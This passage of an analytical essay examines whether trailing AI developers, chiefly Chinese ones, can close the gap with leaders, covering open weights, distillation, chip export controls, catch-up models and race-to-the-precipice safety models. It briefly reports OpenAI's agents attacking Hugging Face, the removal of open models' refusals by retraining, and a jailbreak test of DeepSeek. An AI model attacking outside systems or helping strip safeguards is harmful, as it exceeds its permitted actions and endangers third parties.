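Other trailing developers can start from published weights instead of training a model from scratch. They can also distill an open model without needing an account that could be blocked. With K3, Moonshot released a 47-page technical report and software for running attention, connecting experts and operating agents (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). Moonshot claims that the new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure, but a rival that reproduced even half of the gain would save a lot of compute.

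If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs, as American agencies allege, the release also passes some of Anthropic's work on to everyone else. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* describes open models in that case as hitchhiking on the closed developers' spending.

The leader learns from the release too, so the gap doesn't necessarily narrow. The leader can also test the published model to measure how far behind its rival is. A developer that publishes everything as soon as it is ready gives up any chance of catching up before the leader notices, though Moonshot was probably too far behind to do that anyway.

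A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a closed model can restrict access the same day. It cannot recall an open model's weights once people have copied them, so it can only publish a warning and take more care with the next model.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests by adjusting their weights, but anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Companies that host closed models also filter requests and answers, and they can ban accounts. A downloaded model has neither protection unless its user installs one. Ruiz and Patel note that OpenAI left content filters for gpt-oss to the people who run it.

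### Safety and the concentration of power

Removing restrictions can help defenders. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, because closed models limit cybersecurity work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that open weights let outsiders audit a model themselves.

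Zuckerberg's more ambitious argument is that if one person had a superhuman ability to break into computers, nearly every system would be at risk, but if everyone had it, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses. He also expects defenders to get more out of the same model than criminals because they will have more compute. His argument is more plausible for software that updates itself than for old hospital systems or for biology. He admits that there is little history to show how large the biological risk is. He says developers should adjust their approach if harmful cases appear, though by then they could adjust only the models they had not yet released.

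The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called open-sourcing "sheer catastrophe". OpenAI and Anthropic argue for keeping powerful models contained, while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google have backed openness, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. These positions fit the companies' commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to closed models and the other four earn most of theirs from other businesses.

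Part of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. According to earlier work reviewed in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the risk of an open model depends on the substitutes already available. Withholding a model delays no attacker if an equally capable one is already free to download, but it gives defenders three more months if the next comparable release is three months away. By this reasoning, Muse Spark Open probably added little risk in coding, because three better Chinese models were already available. K3 probably added more when it came out, because it got much further in the simulated network attack than GLM-5.2 had.

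Several developers can each argue that their own release hardly matters because a rival will soon publish something similar. If they all act on that belief, dangerous capabilities become public earlier than they would have if each had waited for the others.

Supporters also value open weights as a check on a few powerful companies. A company that holds a copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it or change the terms. But most users still depend on cloud providers to run a model that needs 64 chips, and the largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The supply of new open models is also insecure, because a developer has less reason to keep releasing them as it pulls ahead of the other free models.

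## What decides whether the gap closes or widens

A trailing developer advances through its own research and through what it learns from the leader. Economists have used the same idea since the 1960s to explain why poorer countries and slower firms sometimes catch up. Their equation for catching up can't predict the gap between AI developers, because nobody has measured all of its terms, but it shows which conditions would make the gap grow.

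### A catch-up equation

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) assumes that a follower adopts new techniques faster the further behind it is. As long as the frontier keeps moving, such a follower never catches up, but settles at the distance where it learns just fast enough to keep pace. The follower in this model discovers nothing itself, so *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) adds a term for the follower's own growth.

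For AI developers, let $a_L$ be the leader's yearly progress in index points and $a_F$ the progress the follower would make without the leader. Let $\lambda$ be the learning rate, so that a follower $G$ points behind gains $\lambda G$ points a year from the leader's work. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = a_L - a_F - \lambda G, \qquad G^* = \frac{a_L - a_F}{\lambda},$$

where $G^*$ is the gap at which the two stay the same distance apart. The frontier rises about 15 points a year on the Epoch index. Assume that the follower makes 9 points a year by itself and has a learning rate of 1. The gap settles at 6 points, or about 5 months. Halving the learning rate doubles it to 12 points, or about 10 months.

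The 9 and the 1 are assumptions. Other pairs fit a 6-point gap equally well, such as 3 points of the follower's own progress and a learning rate of 2. That follower would depend more on the leader, as does the one in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan's follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, a rate of about 1.3 a year, and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Gan chose these values to reproduce a scenario and doesn't present them as measurements.

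The two followers would respond differently to the same policy.

| Change | Follower with 9 points of its own, learning rate 1 | Follower with 3 points of its own, learning rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 points, 5 months | 6 points, 5 months |
| own progress halves | 10.5 points, 8 months | 6.8 points, 5 months |
| learning rate halves | 12 points, 10 months | 12 points, 10 months |
| both halve | 21 points, 17 months | 13.5 points, 11 months |

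If followers depend heavily on the leader, restricting their access to chips has little effect on the gap unless it also slows their learning. Either way, the gap takes years to reach its new level. If the first follower's learning rate halved today, that follower would be 8.4 points behind the leader after one year and 9.8 after two.

### Chips and the follower's own progress

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent them abroad, because the rules covered sales but not use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business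 Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The US government may have had reasons to leave this route open. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that renting let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, protected American cloud companies' market share and preserved leverage for later.

On 31 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for advanced chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips might have reached such subsidiaries (Financial Express, *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*). But Nvidia said it had already needed licences for these sales, and lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech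 firms?*). Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

The restrictions on renting came in November. Early in the month, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for data centres outside the United States that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among them. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia,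 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

The limit is low for a developer near the frontier. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 750 of them would take about a year to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the rule doesn't ban larger arrangements. Officials will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect depends on how many they approve.

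Even losing all its rented chips might have only a modest effect on the average Chinese developer. Losing that quarter of its compute would increase its compute disadvantage by a third. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 6 to 16 a year, the loss would add only one to two months to the developer's lag.

The loss would affect some developers more than others, however. Moonshot rents its compute and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters, in a report published by The Business Times, that losing all foreign capacity could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. The same person estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe, although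 the licence requirement applies there too.

Zhipu's latest delay began before the November rule could have had much effect. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Reuters source who blamed distillation defences for part of the delay expects the chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims a new design lets it match models about three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm that, Zhipu will have made up for part of the chip shortage.

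Money limits followers as well. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with Microsoft's spending of about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even if the US lifted its controls, Chinese start-ups would struggle to buy as many chips as the leaders.

### Talent, electricity and data

Anthropic accepts that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that none of these helps much without enough compute. This is clearly right for electricity, because cheap power helps to run inefficient chips but cannot make up for a shortage of them.

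China's supposed data advantage is also weak. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Chinese and American developers therefore pre-train on much the same text. Pre-training also accounts for a shrinking share of compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and should use about 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised material, such as software bugs with tested fixes, and large amounts of surveillance footage can't replace it.

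The American advantage in talent is harder to dismiss. According to research Qian cites, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. Leading Chinese developers also pay only about an eighth as much as American ones. But the first figure excludes researchers who trained in China and never left. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That could be a weakness, but if DeepSeek can stay within a year of the frontier with so few people, those people may be unusually good.

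Skilled staff probably matter most for learning from the leader. Nelson and Phelps developed their model to explain why better-educated farmers adopted new techniques earlier. These farmers could judge from a journal which techniques were worth trying. Similarly, a good engineer can reconstruct a rival's method from a vague technical report. Talent can therefore offset only part of a chip shortage, because the engineer still needs compute to test the reconstruction.

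### What secrecy does to learning

Secrecy can delay learning or reduce how much a follower ever learns. If a leader reveals everything three months late, a follower learns from the leader's level of three months earlier. In the example with a 6-point gap, this widens the gap by 3.75 points, which equals three months of the leader's progress. If the leader permanently hides half of what followers used to learn from, the gap doubles.

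If the leader delays its models as well as its methods, public comparisons don't capture the first kind of secrecy, and they still show a gap of 6 points when the real gap is 9.75. If the leader instead hides a released model's reasoning, outsiders can test the model immediately but have less to imitate. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is struggling with this.

Followers may also learn less from each other. Anthropic says Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, although Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July. Some followers may become more cautious about distillation. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times.

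It is uncertain how much followers learn from leaders. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the skills where they lag, as the catch-up equation predicts. But after controlling for the level of the developer's previous model, stronger rivals in a skill did not predict a better new model. The estimated effect was −0.078 points for each point of rival strength, with a standard error of 0.116. A learning rate of 1 and a new model every six months would imply an effect of about 0.4. Weak skills may be easier to improve regardless of how strong rivals are. However, the study removes progress shared by all developers in a quarter, so it cannot detect learning that improves every model at once.

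### AI that speeds up AI research

Leaders use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a better model can speed up work on the next one. Suppose each point of lead adds $k$ points a year to the difference between the two developers' own progress. The gap then settles at

$$G^* = \frac{a_L - a_F}{\lambda - k},$$

where $a_L - a_F$ is now the difference that would remain if both had equally good models. With a difference of 6 and a learning rate of 1, a $k$ of 0.2 raises the gap from 6 to 7.5 points, and a $k$ of 0.5 raises it to 12. If $k$ is 1 or more, the gap never settles, because a larger lead speeds up the leader's research by more than the follower gains from learning. For a developer that advances 15 points a year, a $k$ of 1 means that a 15-point lead doubles its research speed.

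Faster research increases the gap in capability much more than the gap in time. If the leader's progress doubled to 30 points a year and nothing else changed, the gap would grow from 6 points to 21, but the lag only from about 5 months to 8. The effect is even larger in Gan's scenario, where research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute as models go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A follower that stayed six months behind throughout would trail by 6% of the distance between those two levels at the start and about 71% at the end.

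A follower could also fall too far behind to learn. In another version of Benhabib and Spiegel's model, techniques far ahead of the follower's own are harder to adopt, which limits how much growth the follower can get from learning. If the follower's growth without learning trails the leader's by more than that limit, the leader pulls away permanently. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated how much schooling a country needed in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. An AI developer could be in the same position if it had too few chips to try out the leader's methods.

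Anthropic believes such a loop is forming as models do more of the research that turns compute into better methods. Its paper on US-China competition doesn't estimate how much faster the research has become. Firefox's developers made many more security fixes after they got Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that a new model can greatly speed up some engineering work. But fixing a known kind of fault is easier to automate than deciding which experiment to run, and large experiments still take time on scarce chips even when a model writes the code quickly.

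The general measurements don't yet show a self-sustaining loop. Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress since September 2024 at a steady 14 points a year on its index, although leading developers' spending on compute was rising several-fold a year. Help from AI may only have offset the growing difficulty of the work, or it may have become useful too recently to affect the trend. The index could also miss faster progress in models that leaders haven't released.

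Followers also benefit from the leader's tools. Anthropic says Chinese developers use American models to accelerate their own research. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how much better its private models are than the best ones its rivals can use, so it has a reason to delay releasing its strongest research tools.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that the US and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. In its first scenario, governments stop chip smuggling, block Chinese access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. Chinese developers then don't match the American advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, governments leave these routes open and Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones. China then gains an advantage by adopting AI faster and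 selling it cheaply abroad.

Most of these policies would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the numbers. A follower seven months behind at the end of 2026 would be 12 months behind at the end of 2028 if it made 19 months' worth of the leader's progress in those 24 months. It would be 24 months behind if it made only seven months' worth. A 12-month gap therefore requires a moderate slowdown, while a 24-month gap requires followers to progress at less than a third of the leader's pace.

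Chip controls alone are unlikely to achieve even that moderate slowdown if followers still learn freely. With a learning rate of 1, a follower that did no research of its own would settle 12 months behind. The learning rate would have to fall to 0.5 or below for the lag to reach 24 months. Anthropic's proposal to act against distillation as well as chip access is consistent with this. But followers also learn from published papers, open-weight models and new employees, which the proposal mostly does not address.

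The main objection to export controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their best competitor. Moonshot, for example, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to one of Reuters' sources. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the United States would benefit from selling more chips to China. Anthropic replies that China began its major chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese developers are still short of compute. It also cites an estimate that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

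That estimate shows that the controls have left a large gap, but it doesn't rule out that they have sped up Chinese chipmaking. Huawei's share could fall even if its output grew quickly, as long as Nvidia's grew faster. Nobody can observe how much Huawei would have produced without the controls. In the short run, extra orders can't help Huawei much while it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Over several years, revenue from those orders could pay for new factories, unless limits on chipmaking equipment kept those factories from producing advanced chips.

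Scarcity may push a follower to find more efficient methods, such as those Zhipu claims for GLM-5.4, but a leader can adopt them too if the follower publishes them. Much of the disagreement over export controls is about timing. If the decisive advances come in 2028, as Anthropic expects, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would arrive too late to matter. If AI continues to develop gradually for decades, the harm to the United States from helping that industry could outweigh the benefit of a few extra months of lead.

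### Observations that would separate these explanations

Mistral and other trailing developers outside China can buy advanced chips, which makes them a useful comparison for Chinese developers. If Chinese developers fell behind in 2027 while Mistral kept pace, the likely cause would be chip controls or China-specific defences against distillation. If both fell behind equally, greater secrecy or faster research at the leading developers would be more likely causes. The comparison would have to account for Mistral's spending on compute, since it has much less money than the leaders.

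Chinese developers also differ in how much foreign computing capacity they rent. If Moonshot's progress slowed sharply after 17 February 2027 while that of Chinese developers with more chips of their own did not, that would point to the loss of foreign capacity. If they all slowed, mostly in reasoning and coding, that would point to defences against distillation.

To test for a self-sustaining loop, researchers would need to know whether leading developers are getting more progress from each unit of compute and each researcher. Faster progress alone wouldn't show this, because leaders are also buying more chips. It would be better evidence if the best models kept improving at an accelerating rate on a fixed set of tests after growth in compute had slowed, with the largest gains at the developers whose private models were furthest ahead.

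The claim that export controls strengthen Chinese chipmaking will take longest to test. The number of Ascend chips sold is weak evidence, since many contain stockpiled foreign memory. Better evidence would be how much high-bandwidth memory Chinese factories produce, and whether a Chinese developer can train a leading model entirely on domestic chips without taking much longer than it would on Nvidia's.

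## Whether being behind leads to greater risk-taking

A trailing developer that cannot get more chips or learn faster can still save time by skipping safety work. It might test a new model for two weeks instead of two months, or release it with known faults. A leader that sees a rival approaching can do the same. If this haste causes a disaster that harms everyone, the race matters even to people who don't care who wins. In researchers' models of such races, whether the follower takes more risks than the leader depends mostly on how badly it wants to avoid losing and how likely it is to win.

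### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, $1 - e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

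In this model, a lead of 1 equals the time a team would gain by dropping all safety work. If the safety work takes ten months in full, a team three months ahead has a lead of 0.3.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

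$$(1-e)\,s \ge s - \Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a three-month lead, it chooses complete safety when enmity is 0.3. Its safety level falls to 0.5 when enmity is 0.6. When enmity is 1, it falls to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

The follower takes more risk than the leader. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the follower's safety level is 0.2 and the leader's is 0.5. But the follower loses and never builds its unsafe AI, so the danger comes from the leader, which has cut its own safety to stay ahead.

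Anything that makes losing less painful lets the leader be more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. If firms pledge half and consider the donations 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33. The leader with a three-month lead would then choose a safety level of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

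### What rivals know about each other

Teams may not know who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. A higher $\mu$ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | $\mu$ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
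|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest when neither team knows how capable either one is, because a team that might be far ahead has a lot to lose by being careless. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, since it will probably need to cut corners to win. When both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, the risk depends on the gap between them, and teams that discover they are close become reckless.

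In this model even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If $k_i$ is state $i$'s capability minus its safety, its chance of beating state $j$ is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_i-k_j)}},$$

where the $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ is how decisive the race is. An advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when $m$ is 1 and 98% of the time when $m$ is 20. Cutting corners buys more when the race is decisive, so decisive races are usually more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, revealing capabilities increases the risk if $m$ is above about 6 and reduces it if $m$ is lower.

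Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, because research effort then produces more predictable results. Much of AI development since 2020 fits that description. But AI developers compete over a series of models and sell them to different customers, so a small advantage rarely produces a permanent winner.

Another extension of the model, which fits AI better than the original, lets the loser's safety also affect the chance of disaster, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. When states don't know their capabilities and enmity is 0.9, giving both sides equal influence over the outcome cuts the safety they choose by 45%, unless they were already at the maximum. Each state is less willing to prioritize safety when a careless rival can cause the disaster anyway. Trailing AI developers release their models,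 often with weights that nobody can recall, so their carelessness could do harm directly as well as by putting pressure on the leader.

The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the role of information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and in 1957 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. A leader that misjudges its position can therefore behave like a worried laggard. Qian describes American commentators who mistake China's policy goals for existing capabilities, and their error could encourage the same misjudgment in AI.

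The historical evidence is limited, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose four cases to illustrate four predictions, and the American missile programme is clearer evidence of hurried spending than of neglect of safety.

### Distant, frustrated and level rivals

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines a race in which rivals can wait until they understand a technology better, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, which choose only once. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not seem to have appeared in a journal, so its details may change.

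Two rivals each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, a rival below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Each then either waits or deploys a version of the technology. Full deployment means using the most powerful version a rival knows how to build. At level 2, a rival can also deploy partially, using a less powerful version that it understands better. Partial deployment is less likely to win but less likely to cause a disaster. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. If both rivals deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works.

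If there is a disaster, each side gets $-1$. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets $-e$, where $e$ is enmity and is again between 0 and 1. Both sides would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A laggard at level 1 has no safer version to fall back on. It has to choose between full deployment and waiting. Let $h$ be the chance that its attempt ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and let $\delta_0$ be the chance of disaster. If the laggard expects to lose by waiting, waiting gives it $-e$. Deploying gives it $-\delta_0 - (1-h)e$, because it still loses if the attempt fails harmlessly. Deploying is better when

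$$\delta_0 < h\,e.$$

This is a simplification, since in the full model the laggard might catch up while it waits, or the leader might cause a disaster first. But it shows why the laggard's capability and its enmity both matter. If its attempt has a 50% chance of ending the race, the laggard will accept a disaster risk of up to 30% when enmity is 0.6, and up to 15% when enmity is 0.3. A distant laggard whose attempt has a 10% chance of ending the race will accept no more than 6% even when enmity is 0.6, so it is more likely to hold back.

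According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, helping a laggard catch up can make the race either safer or more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, full deployment carries an 11% risk of disaster and partial deployment 1%. A laggard at level 1 that is capable and hostile enough accepts the 11% risk. At level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1% risk, so helping it catch up makes the race safer. If the laggard would otherwise have waited, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because it now has a version it is willing to deploy.

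A safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. The table shows results for an enmity of 0.3, with the leader starting at level 2 and the laggard at level 1.

| Disaster risk of each full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 17% | deploys fully | deploys fully | deploy fully |
| about 17% to 20% | deploys partially | waits | deploy fully |
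| above about 20% | waits | waits | deploy partially |

Suppose safety researchers reduce the risk of a full deployment from 18% to 16%. The laggard stops waiting and the leader switches to its most powerful version, so the total chance of disaster rises. A much larger safety improvement would lower the total chance. When the risk of a full deployment is above 17%, the table shows the safest outcome rational rivals could reach. They might reach a more dangerous one, since each may be willing to hold back only if it expects the other to.

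These results depend on the assumptions that the first success ends the race permanently and that a laggard's chance of success does not fall as the leader moves further ahead. The model also leaves out the cost of research, so it cannot show whether the discouragement effect would make a laggard stop spending before it became capable enough to be dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its model assumes that the winner takes everything and gains lasting dominance over the loser, and that a disaster harms both sides equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when each side compares moving now with waiting, so fear of a disaster holds neither side back. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the harm doesn't cancel out, because a laggard adds to the chance of a disaster only if it deploys. The two models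 therefore differ partly in whether one side's restraint prevents a disaster or only lets the other side cause it.

### When more resources make developers safer

A poorer developer might neglect safety because it lacks the resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe depends on the number of firms.

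When few firms compete, AGI is worth the risk for the firm that reaches it. More resources can then make AGI safer, because firms have room to invest in safety as well as speed (UChicago Harris, 2026). Above a critical number of firms, the effect of more resources reverses. Competition pushes so much of each firm's budget into speed that AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner.

Firms still race at that point because staying out doesn't protect them if AGI goes badly. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of going well, in which case the winner gains 100, and a 40% chance of going badly, in which case everyone loses 300. The winner's expected payoff is $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 300 = -60$. A firm that drops out while a rival builds AGI has an expected payoff of $-0.4 \times 300 = -120$. Each firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but would rather win the race than let a rival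 win it.

This complicates the case for restricting a trailing developer's chips, because restrictions could delay the developer but also leave it less to spend on safety. However, the model's result concerns the resources of each firm in the market, and doesn't directly show what happens when only the weaker firm loses them. A trailing developer might respond by cutting safety work first, since customers notice a weak model sooner than a poorly tested one. Or it might fall so far behind that its unsafe models could do little harm.

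Economists also disagree about whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that they do, because splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues agree for most cases. But Polborn, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had earlier built a model in which additional players make everyone less reckless (Polborn 2025). In that model, all players end up equally reckless, even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine whether a given level of recklessness can last. If so, trailing developers would take the same amount of risk as leading ones.

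### People and language models in race games

Laboratory experiments can test how players respond to being ahead or behind under fixed rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, while those who fell behind kept choosing it.

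*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in more detail. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but each time the winner had chosen Unsafe raised their risk of losing everything they had earned. With the maximum risk set at 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

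The loser faced no such risk, because it kept its earnings from every round. An Unsafe choice earned 1.4 more per round than a Safe one, whatever the other player did, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe every time and lose nothing by it. This alone could lead people who are behind to play unsafely more often, even if they aren't desperate to win. The game also had no shared disaster, since a winner's bad luck hurt only that winner. In the race models, by contrast, the fear of hurting themselves along with everyone else restrains players who are behind.

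The result about position was also exploratory. The researchers' preregistered comparison, between the two higher levels of risk, showed no clear difference. In the human data, the opponent's previous choice predicted a player's next choice better than anything else Pham and colleagues examined, accounting for about 48% of their statistical model's predictive weight. Players' positions also depended partly on their own choices rather than being assigned, and winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

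Pham and colleagues had language models play a version of the game with three to five players. The table shows how often two OpenAI models chose Unsafe. In some races, the instructions also described the executive of the model's imaginary company as cautious or keen on risk.

| Model and description | In the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
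| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, keen on risk | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people did, if its instructions included no description of an executive. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, it took more risks when it was ahead. Being ahead or behind hardly affected GPT-5.4-nano's risk-taking. Changing one sentence can reverse the effect, so these results are very weak evidence about companies.

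It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, and found that it answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but could work out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not report this test for the models in the table.

### Safety at leading and trailing developers

Published tests of AI models somewhat support the idea that trailing developers are less careful. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The American models CAISI tested complied with 8%. These figures are more than a year old and don't describe DeepSeek's current models.

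The gap was large, but DeepSeek differed from the American leaders in many ways besides being behind. It had less money and fewer staff, operated under different laws, and published its weights. A developer that publishes weights has less reason to perfect its model's refusals, because users can remove them. DeepSeek may also have put effort into restrictions that matter to Chinese regulators but not to an American agency. A test that included Meta or Mistral while they were trailing would help separate these explanations.

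Release decisions also suggest that trailing developers take more risks. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, while Moonshot soon published Kimi K3's weights. In Armstrong's model, only a developer with a lead has room for this kind of caution. But Moonshot also had commercial reasons to publish, and Anthropic's models were better at breaking into software, so releasing one carelessly could have done more damage.

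Leading developers have also had serious failures. OpenAI was one of the leaders in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A lead therefore doesn't guarantee careful work, but the attack doesn't show that leaders are more careless than other developers. A leader's agents can do things that a weaker model would fail at, so the same mistake in supervision may be harmless at one company and cause a break-in at another. Leaders also run more agents and attract more outside investigation. An incident at a smaller developer could remain unknown, especially if it harmed nobody outside the company.

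Refusal rates and incidents also measure different things from the safety level $s$ in the theoretical models. An AI system can refuse every dangerous request from a user and still act dangerously when it works alone. Testing the theory requires knowing the chance that a developer's haste causes a disaster, which nobody can observe directly. The time and compute a developer spends on testing before each release would be a closer substitute, but few companies publish these figures in a comparable form.

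Studying the same developer as its position changes would remove many of the other differences between leaders and laggards. Google and OpenAI, for example, have each overtaken the other. If pressure from trailing rivals causes leaders to cut corners, each company should have shortened its testing when the other came close. Stafford and colleagues would instead expect a hostile laggard to become more careful as it caught up. Meta stopped releasing its best models openly as it approached the front, but it may have had commercial reasons, and keeping a model closed doesn't show how thoroughly a company has tested it.

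## Agreements to slow down between unequal rivals

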